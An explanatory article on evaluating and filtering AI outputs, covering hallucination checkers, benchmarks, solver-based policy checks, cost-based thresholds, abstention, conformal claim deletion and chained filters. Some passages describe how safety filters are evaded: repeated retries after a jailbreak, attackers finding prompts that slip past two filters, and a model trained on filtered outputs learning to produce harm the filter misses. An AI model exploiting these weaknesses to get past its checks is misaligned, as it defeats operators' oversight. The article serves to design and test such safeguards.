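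MiniCheck returns a score between 0 and 1. If there are several documents, it accepts the claim when the best one passes the threshold:

supported if max over j of score(document j, claim) > 0.5

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Random guessing scores 50%. The largest original MiniCheck model, with 770 million parameters, scored 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. An entailment classifier with 11 billion parameters scored 61.0%, so the training data mattered more than model size.

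Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, developed the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), which is also a classifier that scores a text between 0 and 1. Vectara counts any text scoring below 0.5 as a hallucination. It argues in *HHEM 2.1* that using one language model to judge another can create an "echo chamber". A classifier can still have some of this problem, because its training data may come from a language model, as MiniCheck's does.

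The third option is to give a large language model the source and the claim and ask whether the source supports the claim. The table shows the average macro-F1 over 12 datasets in Si and colleagues' tests. Macro-F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. The costs are for 1,200 claims.

| Checker | Type | Macro-F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | small classifier | 75.6 | not given |
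| MiniCheck (7B) | dedicated checker | 80.7 | not given |
| o3 | large model | 82.1 | $8.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | large model | 83.0 | $11.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | large model | 84.4 | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | large model | 86.1 | $15.30 |
| FaithLens (8B) | dedicated checker | 86.4 | $0.10 |

FaithLens is the team's own model, and its lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to mean much, but it is far cheaper. Checking a response with 30 claims would cost about 38 cents with GPT-5.2 and a quarter of a cent with FaithLens.

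FaithLens also explains its verdicts. Its training rewarded explanations that helped a weaker model reach the correct label. This encourages clear explanations, but an explanation can lead a reader to the right label without describing how the checker reached its verdict.

Newer large models are not always good at this task. On the English part of one test in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro classified 84.9% of cases correctly and GPT-5.4 only 71.3%. Their F1 scores for marking the exact words in error were 73% and 43%. Models that hallucinated less also located errors better, which suggests that they rely partly on knowledge from training. A support checker that does this may approve a true claim that the source doesn't contain.

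### From single claims to whole responses

Most of the datasets in that table come from LLM-AggreFact, which Tang and colleagues assembled from ten earlier datasets and which now has 11. Each example consists of a document, a claim and a human label. The claims come from summaries, answers to search queries and similar text, nearly all of it written by models. A checker that scores well on single claims can still make many mistakes on whole responses, because false alarms add up, as they do when a streaming filter checks a response repeatedly. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one claim in 79% of responses that contain 30 claims, all supported.

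RAGTruth tests whole responses. Niu and colleagues collected 2,965 inputs, each with source material, and had six models respond to every one. The tasks were answering everyday questions from three passages, describing a business from structured data, and summarising news. Two annotators marked the unsupported phrases in each response, with a third review if they differed considerably. At least one unsupported phrase was found in 43% of the 17,790 responses.

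Some of these errors are hard to see because every part of the claim appears in the source. In one example, a passage states that 3D ultrasound scans are best between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The response recommends weeks 20 to 32 "for the best pictures". A checker that only looks for matching numbers would miss this error.

*Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (Vukovic, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares many checkers on RAGTruth. The paper's own method, TeQHallu, has a language model turn the source into a database and write queries to look up the facts in the response. The figures are percentages averaged over the three tasks.

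| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 48.2 | 95.4 | 61.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, claim by claim | 53.3 | 91.7 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with TeQHallu | 61.7 | 88.9 | 71.3 |
| LettuceDetect-large (396M) | 73.5 | 72.5 | 72.8 |
| RAG-HAT (8B) | 82.4 | 74.4 | 78.0 |

The paper describes RAG-HAT as the only system that outperforms TeQHallu, but LettuceDetect-large is also slightly ahead in this table. Both are smaller models trained for the task, while TeQHallu needs no such training.

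Gemini finds nearly all the faulty responses but flags far too many good ones. The recall figures for question answering suggest that about 160 of the 900 test responses contained a hallucination. If so, Gemini wrongly flagged about 49% of the good answers when asked directly and 27% with TeQHallu, while RAG-HAT wrongly flagged 5%. Only RAG-HAT has a false-alarm rate low enough for automatic blocking. TeQHallu's higher recall would be more useful if people review what it flags.

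### Harder summaries and longer documents

To make FaithBench difficult, its developers chose 75 articles with summaries that existing detectors had disagreed on most, then collected new summaries of each article from ten models. Annotators labelled every problem as unwanted, benign (true but absent from the article) or questionable. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, ran checkers on FaithBench and the summaries from three older datasets, leaving out the benign and questionable FaithBench cases. The table gives the checkers' balanced accuracy in percent.

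| Checker | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open, whole summary | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, claim by claim | 73.2 | 67.7 | 60.9 | 66.7 |
| MiniCheck (7B), whole summary | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |
| MiniCheck (7B), claim by claim | 74.3 | 73.3 | 76.9 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o, whole summary | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 |
| o3-mini, whole summary | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 |

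Splitting helped both small checkers on FaithBench but made them worse on most of the other sets. HHEM's low FaithBench score for whole summaries is partly unfair, because HHEM was one of the detectors whose disagreements were used to choose the test's articles. The same applies to GPT-4o.

Tamber and colleagues did much better with FaithJudge, which shows the judge nine other summaries of the same article with their human annotations. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose to 84.0%. It caught 81% of the unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 13% of the consistent summaries. Of the summaries with benign additions, it flagged 34 and passed 50. FaithJudge only works for documents that have such annotations, but it could suit an assistant that answers thousands of questions from one guest guide.

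Google's FACTS Grounding has 1,719 examples, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). People wrote requests that call for long answers based on documents of up to 32,000 tokens. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes the second version, which uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges. A response passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support.

The researchers compared the judges with human ratings of 320 responses. Both judges had a macro-F1 of about 65%, and readers can work out the errors behind that figure from the published scores.

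| Judge | Unsupported responses caught | Supported responses wrongly rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 (49%) | 42 of 252 (17%) | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 (68%) | 69 of 252 (27%) | 72% |

Approving every response would give a higher accuracy, 79%. These judges may be good enough to rank models by their average scores over many responses, provided they don't favour particular models. Their error rates are too high for deciding whether to show a user a particular long answer.

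### True statements that mislead

A response can avoid unsupported claims by giving almost no information. In an example from the FACTS paper, a user asks why a company's revenue fell, and the response only mentions "challenges" that affected revenue. That claim is supported by the document but doesn't answer the question. FACTS therefore has its judges also decide whether the response sufficiently addresses the request, and counts the response as inaccurate if it doesn't.

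This works for vague answers but may miss a specific answer that omits something important. Suppose the hotel guide allows free cancellation until 48 hours before arrival, except during the June festival. If an assistant tells a June guest about the 48 hours but not the exception, it has answered the question, and the checker will find a sentence in the guide that supports the claim. An operator can catch the omission by having the software list the conditions in the relevant passage and check whether the response mentions each one that applies to the user. It is hard to decide which conditions matter, but a response that repeated all of them would be unreadable.

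### When the labels are wrong

People who read the same document often disagree about what it supports. RAGTruth's two annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of marked phrases. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares RAGTruth's original labels with a refined set. The two sets differ in 1,546 cases, including 676 where the original annotators had marked nothing. Of the 3,540 phrases added in the refined set, 39% are generalisations that go beyond the source and 25% are inconsistencies in numbers or logic. When checkers are scored against the original labels, some of their apparent false alarms may therefore be real errors.

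In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for bad labels in 1,749 examples from 14 datasets. They ran four large models on every example and examined 344 cases where a model disagreed with the label and gave a convincing reason. The label was wrong in 117 cases, the model was wrong in 68, and the other 159 were ambiguous. At first, two annotators agreed on only about half of these cases.

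In some cases, whether a document supports a claim has no right answer until the operator writes a rule. One example requires knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United, which the document doesn't explain. Other cases involve precision, such as whether a document that gives 1,000.3 supports a claim of 1,000.

After the team removed ambiguous examples and corrected labels, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among nine checkers, behind larger models it had previously outscored. The cleaning may have favoured large models, because it could find only errors that at least one of them had detected. The team reduced this bias by excluding the four models used for cleaning from the ranking. MiniCheck is probably weaker on claims that need several steps of reasoning, since it also clearly trailed the best large model on the two datasets designed to test this.

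Seo and colleagues also found that adding nine worked examples to the prompt made 11 of the 12 large models they tested better checkers. An operator can use such examples to show the model how to decide ambiguous cases.

### Evidence from a search

Without a supplied document, the software has to find one. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a model-written biography into facts and checks each against passages from Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that the passages support. Tang and colleagues note that a biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 facts, and that comparing each with five passages takes 130 to 205 checks. At the prices in Si and colleagues' tests, those checks would cost roughly $1.70 to $2.60 with GPT-5.2 and one or two cents with FaithLens.

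Google DeepMind's SAFE (2024) replaced Wikipedia with web search. For each fact, a language model writes a query, reads the results, searches again if necessary and then gives a verdict. In its developers' tests, SAFE agreed with paid human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts, and it was right in 76 of the 100 disagreements they examined. It cost about 19 cents per response, compared with $4 for the human annotators. The 76 cases show that the annotators were a fairly weak standard, so the comparison does not mean that SAFE would beat an expert.

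More recent work suggests that finding good evidence is the harder part. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each model had to match PolitiFact's rating on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The paper concludes that models need curated evidence to do this reliably, even if they can reason and search the web. Matching a six-point scale is harder than deciding between true and false, and the choice between "mostly true" and "half true" can be a matter of judgement. But if a checker can't find good evidence for a claim that professionals have already investigated, it will probably struggle with claims that nobody has investigated.

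A search can miss the evidence for a true claim, making the claim appear unsupported. If the search finds the right passage for 90% of true claims, and the checker detects support in 95% of those passages, only about 86% of true claims will get the right label. The checker should therefore report "no evidence found" separately from "false", especially for claims about recent events and little-known people.

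The search may also return a page that is wrong or only seems relevant. Under MiniCheck's rule, one document is enough to support a claim, so every extra document adds a chance of wrongly accepting a claim. Requiring two sources helps less than it seems to, because websites often copy from each other.

The same rule can miss support that is spread across documents. For example, checking that one hotel is cheaper than another may require both hotels' price lists. Tang and colleagues suggest joining such documents into one text, although they didn't need to do this for their datasets.

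### Does the citation exist, and does it support the sentence?

A citation needs two tests, the first of which is whether the source exists. Software can look up the title or identifier in a library catalogue or publisher's database and compare the authors, year and journal. It should check every detail, because an invented reference may combine a real author with a plausible title, or attach a real identifier to the wrong paper. A missing record is weaker evidence of fabrication for an old book or a local report, which the database may not cover.

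The second test is whether the source supports the sentence, which is the same comparison as for a supplied document. For a whole response, citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited sources support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. If a response has ten sentences, eight of them supported, and 12 citations, nine of which support their sentences, its recall is 80% and its precision is 75%. Adding more citations to every sentence could raise recall while lowering precision.

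LLM-AggreFact includes two datasets that resemble this task. WiCE contains Wikipedia claims with the sources they cite, and ClaimVerify contains sentences from search engines' answers. In Si and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 had a macro-F1 score of 87.8% on WiCE and 88.6% on ClaimVerify, MiniCheck had 85.9% and 85.6%, and FaithLens had 85.6% and 89.4%. These tests supply the source text, but in practice the software may reach only an abstract or a login page, and a claim about a detail in the full paper will then appear unsupported.

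### Running code and redoing sums

A program can often replace the checker's judgement for code and calculations. To test code, it runs the code in an isolated environment with chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. The test is exact for those inputs but doesn't cover others.

Suppose an assistant writes a function for the hotel's cancellation fee, which should be zero if the guest cancels at least 48 hours ahead. The function contains "more than 48" instead of "at least 48". Tests at 72 hours and 12 hours will both pass, and only a test at exactly 48 hours will expose the mistake. Stroebl and colleagues found the same weakness in HumanEval's standard tests. If the assistant also writes the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into them.

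Arithmetic is easier to check. If a response states that three nights at €120 come to €380, the software can extract the calculation and recompute it as €360. It needs a rounding rule so that it doesn't reject "about a third" for 33.3%. Recomputing can't show whether €120 is the right price or whether the guest is staying three nights, so the inputs still have to be checked against the booking.

### An exact proof from a wrong translation

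Some policies can be written as logical rules, which a program called a solver can apply without error. Amazon's Bedrock service for AI applications offers this approach as Automated Reasoning checks. A language model converts a company's policy document into variables and rules, which the customer can inspect and test. When the assistant answers a question, a language model translates the question and answer into the same variables, and a solver checks them against the rules.

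Suppose the assistant tells a guest that cancelling 30 hours before arrival is free. The policy and the case might become:

hours ≥ 48 → free

hours = 30

The solver tests whether the claim "free" can be true under the rules and facts, and whether it can be false.

| Can the claim be true? | Can it be false? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | the claim follows from the policy |
| no | yes | the claim contradicts the policy |
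| yes | yes | the policy doesn't settle the claim |
| no | no | the rules and facts contradict each other |

Here the result is that the policy doesn't settle the claim, because the rule covers only guests who cancel at least 48 hours ahead. Most people would read "free cancellation until 48 hours before arrival" as also meaning that later cancellations are not free. The translation needs a second rule:

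hours < 48 → not free

With this rule, the solver correctly finds a contradiction. But if the language model had reversed the sign in the first rule and written "hours ≤ 48 → free", with no second rule, the solver would have given a valid proof that the guest pays nothing, even though the guest would in fact be charged.

*LEANGUARD* (2026), which covers using formal proofs to check AI agents' actions, notes that the reliability of such methods depends on the translation. It also cites work on a subtler problem, wrong translations that leave the solver's verdict unchanged. For example, if the translated rule used "more than 48" instead of "at least 48", the solver would still give the right answer for a guest who cancels 30 or 72 hours ahead, so a customer who tested only those cases would conclude the translation was correct.

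TeQHallu's database has the same weakness. A query returns exactly what the database contains, but the language model may have left something out when building it. Vukovic and colleagues checked 150 source documents by hand and found that the translation kept all the information in 85% of them, with 94% for structured business data and 80% for the passages used in question answering. A correct claim about an omitted detail could therefore look unsupported. TeQHallu gives the query results and relevant text back to the language model for the final decision, which may correct some of these errors but also means that the verdict isn't exact.

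One precaution is to look for problems in the policy before translating it. In *VeriGuard* (2025), a language model searches a written security policy and its logical statements for ambiguities, hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and a model then settles the unclear points. It could settle them in a way the policy's owner didn't intend, so the owner should review those decisions. The owner can also test the finished rules on cases with known answers, such as a guest who cancels exactly 48 hours before arrival.

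## Acting on the scores: blocking, abstaining, correcting and combining checks

A solver gives a definite verdict, but most checks return a score, and the operator has to decide how the software acts on it. The standard rule, which Elkan set out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost.

### A threshold from costs

Let p be the probability that a response is harmful, C_miss the cost of delivering a harmful response and C_block the cost of blocking a good one. Delivering the response costs p × C_miss on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × C_block. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

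p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a wrongful block, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. If it does only twice as much harm, as mild swearing might, the threshold is 33%. The harm of a wrongful block, C_block, is easy to underestimate. *TWGuard* (2026), which describes a guard adapted to local language use, reports that in its developers' experience of running the guard, false positives substantially worsened the user experience and raised maintenance costs.

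The formula requires the real probability of harm, and a guard's score can be far from that even if the guard is calibrated on its test set. Suppose half of the test responses are harmful, but only one in 1,000 is in real traffic. If nothing else differs, the real odds of harm are the guard's odds divided by 999. A score of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) then means a real probability of 0.9%, so the operator should deliver the response. The score has to reach about 95% before the real probability passes 2%. An operator who set the guard's threshold to 2% would block responses whose real probability of harm is as low as about 0.002%.

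A classifier can be accurate and still give unreliable probabilities. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers in its tests, but their confidence scores were less reliable. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guards for images and text. The one that gives only a label had a calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling cut to 1.5%. For the one that reasons first, 99.8% of scores were almost exactly 0 or 1. With scores like these, thresholds of 2% and 95% lead to nearly the same decisions, so the operator can't adjust the filter to reflect how bad it is to miss harmful content compared with blocking safe content.

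### Choosing a threshold on labelled examples

An operator who doesn't trust the probabilities can try many thresholds on labelled responses and keep the one with the lowest total cost. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) tested this on software that sorts support tickets. The modelled costs were 0 for a correct decision, 1 for passing the ticket to a person and 5 for a mistake. Thresholds chosen on labelled data reduced the cost for all four trained classifiers. With these costs, the formula requires at least 80% confidence. In seven set-ups that prompted a language model, it passed every ticket to a person, which prevented mistakes but left people to do all the sorting.

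*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses two other rules. The first, the Youden index, picks the threshold with the largest difference between recall and the false positive rate. It doesn't mention costs, but it implies a ratio between them. With R for recall, FPR for the false positive rate and r for the share of responses that are harmful, the average cost per response is

r × (1 − R) × C_miss + (1 − r) × FPR × C_block

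Maximising R − FPR, the Youden index, minimises this cost only if r × C_miss equals (1 − r) × C_block. When one response in 1,000 is harmful, maximising the index therefore means counting a miss as 999 times as costly as a wrongful block. That ratio may be right for a filter that blocks weapons content, but it is far too high for one that blocks swearing.

The second rule sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example, so that the filter catches all of them. With 200 such examples, a new one of the same kind has about a 1 in 201 chance of scoring below the threshold. But a single mislabelled example can lower the threshold so far that the filter blocks most good responses.

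### Trading answers for accuracy

When the concern is a wrong answer rather than a harmful one, the software can abstain if its confidence is too low. Coverage is the share of questions it still answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. *CorrectGuard* (2026) applies this idea to a guard's own verdicts, ranking them by confidence and calculating the selective risk at each possible cut-off.

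Suppose a model gives ten answers, and the sixth, ninth and tenth most confident are wrong.

| Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 60% | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| 80% | 1 of 8 | 13% |
| 100% | 3 of 10 | 30% |

The average risk over all ten cut-offs, called the area under the risk–coverage curve, is 9.6%. If the confidence scores were useless, it would be 30% on average, because abstaining at random doesn't change the error rate.

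The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested on GPT-5 cut coverage from about 93% to 56% and selective risk from about 47% to 25%.

### How often leading models guess

Models can also abstain on their own. Artificial Analysis measures this with a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues describe in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The questions cover fields such as law, health and software. The model has no documents or search tools, and its instructions are to answer only if it is confident. A second model then grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is

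incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The rate leaves out questions that the model answered correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at maximum effort. Astra therefore gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it didn't get right, which doesn't mean that 59% of all its answers were wrong.

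Google's recent models guess much less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives guessing rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the current version of the test, adds scores for Claude Fable 5.2. The missing figures, marked here with "about", can be calculated using the test's net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

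| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | about 2% | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 |

Fable 5.2 has the best net score and the worst hallucination rate in the table. It answers far more questions correctly than Argon, which leaves fewer for it to get wrong, but it guesses on more than half of those. Fable is the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right one does good, in which case Argon is better.

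A low rate doesn't always mean a model is good. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates at 8%, probably because it declines most questions. The rate also depends on the settings and the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort. Argon's was 15% on the previous set of questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The new version left out questions that had become too easy, but that hardly explains why Argon's rate fell, since correct answers don't count towards it. Comparisons are safest within one version of the test.

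Models have improved a great deal on this test since Jackson and colleagues' original results. The best net score then was 4.8, and a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth of 36.

### Deleting the weakest claims

Abstaining from a long answer because of one doubtful date wastes the rest of it. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) instead removes individual claims until the remaining text is likely to be entirely correct. The operator chooses α, the acceptable share of responses that still contain an error.

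The software first calibrates a cut-off on n example questions. The model answers each question, a program splits the answer into claims and scores them, and people label every claim as true or false. Each answer then has a lowest safe cut-off, above which every remaining claim is true. Suppose an answer has four claims:

| Claim | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | true |
| B | 0.7 | true |
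| C | 0.6 | false |
| D | 0.4 | true |

The cut-off has to be just above 0.6, which removes C but also D, a true claim.

The software sorts the n cut-offs from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. With 50 examples and an α of 20%, that is the 41st. It then deletes every claim in a new response that scores below this cut-off and merges the rest into readable text. The guarantee is

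P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

The proof assumes that the new response is the same kind of case as the 50 examples. Its own safe cut-off is then equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 41 is 41/51, or 80.4%, and in those cases the chosen cut-off is high enough. By the same reasoning, a 99% guarantee takes at least 99 examples. With only 50, it would need a 51st cut-off, which doesn't exist, so the software would have to delete everything.

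The proof assumes that the data are exchangeable, which means that the new case could swap places with any of the examples without changing the probabilities. This assumption would fail if the examples were questions about famous people and the users asked about obscure ones. The guarantee is also an average, so a system can meet an 80% target by being right 95% of the time on one topic and 65% on another.

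Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, using 50 questions from each of three datasets. To score a claim, they generated five more answers and counted how many contained it.

| Task | Fully correct before | Fully correct after | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25–30% | about 80% | about half |
| Search questions | about 78% | about 93% | about a quarter |
| Maths problems | about 75% | about 90% | about a tenth |

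The remaining text is often still useful. In one biography of a Canadian journalist, the method deleted the birth date and award nominations but kept the description of the journalist's career. With so few examples, though, the result depends on which ones the operator labels. When the researchers repeatedly calibrated on half of the questions and tested on the other half, the share of fully correct responses had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

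Deleting claims can also mislead readers. If the hotel assistant correctly mentions the June festival exception but that claim has a low score, the software deletes it, and a festival guest reads a cancellation rule that doesn't apply to her. Deleting a step from a proof causes a similar problem, because later steps may depend on it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) calls Mohri and Hashimoto's scoring "independent" because it tests each claim separately against the truth, and extends the approach to reasoning.

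### When the guarantee fails

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the method on models that received reference material with each question. When they calibrated on GPT-4's claims but tested on another model's responses, the share of fully correct responses could fall below the target. The drop was especially large on maths problems. An operator who changes the main model should therefore label new examples.

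They also replaced some true claims with convincing false ones. As the share of false claims rose, accuracy fell sharply below the target. Adding enough false claims to the calibration examples as well could restore accuracy, but the software then deleted every claim from many more responses.

An empty response counts as fully correct under the guarantee because it contains no false claims. A system can therefore meet a strict target by giving many users empty responses. Chen and colleagues recommend also reporting how many responses keep at least one claim, and how many still contain enough information to answer the question.

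A better score lets the software keep more true claims, and in these tests a small entailment classifier scored claims about as well as the language models did. The paper reports that the language models needed more than 100 times as much computation. Its table implies about 29 times as much for one pass of gpt-oss-20b, so the larger figure may assume that the language model scores each claim five times and averages the results.

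### Trying again

Deleting an error doesn't supply the right answer. The simplest way to get it is to generate another response, which works well if the error was due to chance but is dangerous after a successful jailbreak. If every response to a prompt is harmful and the filter catches 90% of them, the attacker's chance of success rises from 10% with one attempt to 65% with ten. The software should therefore refuse after one or two retries.

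It can also tell the model what was wrong, as the PLLuM team's Guard does before it checks the revised text. For the hotel assistant, the feedback might be that the guide gives 48 hours, not 24. But a check sometimes flags a correct response, and the rewrite may then spoil it. If e is the share of responses that are wrong, a the chance that a rewrite repairs a wrong response and b the chance that it spoils a right one, then

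change in accuracy = e × R × a − (1 − e) × FPR × b

Suppose a detector has a recall of 24% at a 5% false positive rate, which is typical of an AUROC of 75%. Suppose also that rewriting corrects half of the wrong responses it receives and makes a tenth of the right ones wrong.

| Wrong before | Repaired | Spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.20% | 0.45% | +0.75 points |
| 4% | 0.48% | 0.48% | none |
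| 1% | 0.12% | 0.50% | −0.38 points |

The same rewriting step improves a weak model's responses but worsens a strong model's, so an operator who upgrades the main model should check whether the step still helps.

Rewriting is most likely to add errors when the reviser has no new evidence. In Agrawal and colleagues' tests, models that checked their own answers did worse than a plain majority vote. An instruction to "check your answer" gives the reviser no new information, unlike a quotation from the guide, a failed test or a search result. The software also has to run every check again on the revised text, because revision may introduce new faults.

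### Warning the user or asking a person

A warning does less damage than a wrongful block, so an operator can show one at a lower score. But in the example above, where 100 of 1,000 responses are wrong, the detector produces two false warnings for every correct one. Users who see that many false warnings will learn to ignore all warnings. A specific note, such as "the guest guide gives 48 hours", is more useful than a general statement that AI can make mistakes, because the user can check it.

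Showing users a confidence percentage is harder to get right. With an overconfident model such as GPT-5.6-sol, the percentages would make wrong answers look as trustworthy as right ones. Good calibration isn't enough, because users may still treat 70% and 95% alike. To find out whether the percentage helps, developers can compare how often users accept wrong answers and reject right ones with and without it.

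For serious decisions, the software can send the uncertain cases to a person. If a review costs C_review and the reviewer is always right, review is the cheapest option when p lies between

C_review / C_miss and 1 − C_review / C_block

With costs of 50 for a miss, 1 for a wrongful block and 0.2 for a review, the software should deliver responses scored below 0.4%, send those between 0.4% and 80% for review, and block the rest. Most of the responses that the 2% rule would block automatically then go to review instead.

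Reviewers make mistakes and have limited time. Reviewing the 1,089 flags from the earlier base-rate example would take about 36 hours at two minutes each. Most of the flags would be false, so reviewers would be tempted to approve everything. Review also suits documents and support tickets better than a live chat, where the user is waiting.

### Why two filters rarely catch ten times as much

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful responses, and the software blocks a response if either one flags it. If their errors are independent, both miss only 1%. If they miss the same responses, the second filter adds nothing and the joint miss rate stays at 10%. For cases in between, with ρ as the correlation between their misses,

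joint miss rate = 0.01 + 0.09 × ρ

Adding a second filter reduces misses but increases false alarms. Two independent filters that each have a false positive rate of 1% together flag nearly 2% of good responses. The table assumes the same correlation for misses and false alarms.

| Correlation | Harmful responses both miss | Good responses at least one flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.99% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 1.69% |
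| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.50% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 1.00% |

A fair comparison has to include one filter with a lower threshold, which takes less computation than running two. Under the bell-curve assumption from the section on hallucination detectors, allowing one of these filters 2% false alarms instead of 1% would cut its misses from 10% to about 6%. The second filter is worth adding only if the two together do clearly better than that.

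Guards are often trained on the same public datasets, and some share a base model, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Filters that use different information are more likely to make independent errors. Anthropic's probe and classifier, for example, tended to make different mistakes. Attackers increase the correlation, because someone who keeps trying will settle on prompts that get past both filters. An operator can measure the correlation by running both filters on the same harmful responses. If each filter misses 20 out of 200, we would expect both to miss two of the same responses if their errors are independent, and all 20 if their errors coincide.

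Checks for different faults don't catch each other's misses, but their false alarms add up. A claim checker, for example, won't catch a harmful response that the guard missed. If five such checks each have a 1% false positive rate, and their errors are independent, together they will flag 4.9% of good responses.

### Order and delay

When checks run one after another, their delays add up, while checks that run at the same time take only as long as the slowest. Putting the fastest check first saves little time when nearly every response passes it. If it blocks 1% of responses, the later checks still have to run on the other 99%.

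A cascade like Anthropic's saves much more because most responses skip the slower check. If a first check takes 5 milliseconds and sends a tenth of responses to a second that takes 200, the average delay is 25 milliseconds, although the delay for that tenth is 205. However, the second check can't catch harmful responses that the first lets through. If the first sends on 99% of harmful responses and the second catches 90% of those, the cascade catches about 89%. Any step that changes the text, whether by masking, deleting or rewriting, should come before the final safety check, so that the check covers the version the user will read.

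Researchers test whole pipelines less often than single checks. In one of the more informative pipeline tests, Sharma and colleagues replayed attacks on Claude, and the response classifier stopped about three-quarters of those that had passed the other safeguards. This result is a much better guide to the classifier's value than its recall on a separate test set.

*An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) measured the delay of a longer pipeline for traffic systems. Its rule filter, safety classifier, constrained language model and group of judge models together took 118 milliseconds at the 95th percentile, within the 150-millisecond limit. The large models in the same study took more than four seconds to respond, so several checks need not add much to the wait.

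The paper's error rates are less credible. At a threshold of 0.30, it reports a false positive rate of 5.1%, a miss rate of 2.4% and an accuracy of 98.5% for the classifier, but those error rates would put accuracy between 94.9% and 97.6%. It also reports that raising the threshold to 0.42 reduced both kinds of error, which is impossible on the same data because a higher threshold can't lower the miss rate.

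### When the model learns to pass the check

Any system that selects or rewrites responses until they pass will favour those with faults the filter misses, a form of the over-optimisation seen with reward models. Suppose 10% of a model's responses to some prompt are harmful, and 1% are harmful in a way that the filter never recognises. The filter catches the other 9%. If the software retries until a response passes, about 1.1% of the delivered responses are harmful. That is tolerable, but training the model on the responses that passed would stop it producing only the kinds of harmful response that the filter recognises. The filter would then flag almost nothing, and the operator might conclude that the problem was solved.

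One protection is to run a separate check only on a sample of delivered responses, and never use it for selecting, rewriting or training. If the main filter flags fewer responses while the separate check finds as many faults as before, the model has probably learned to get past the filter. Two similar filters may miss the same faults, so the separate check should use different information from the main one, and people should label part of the sample.
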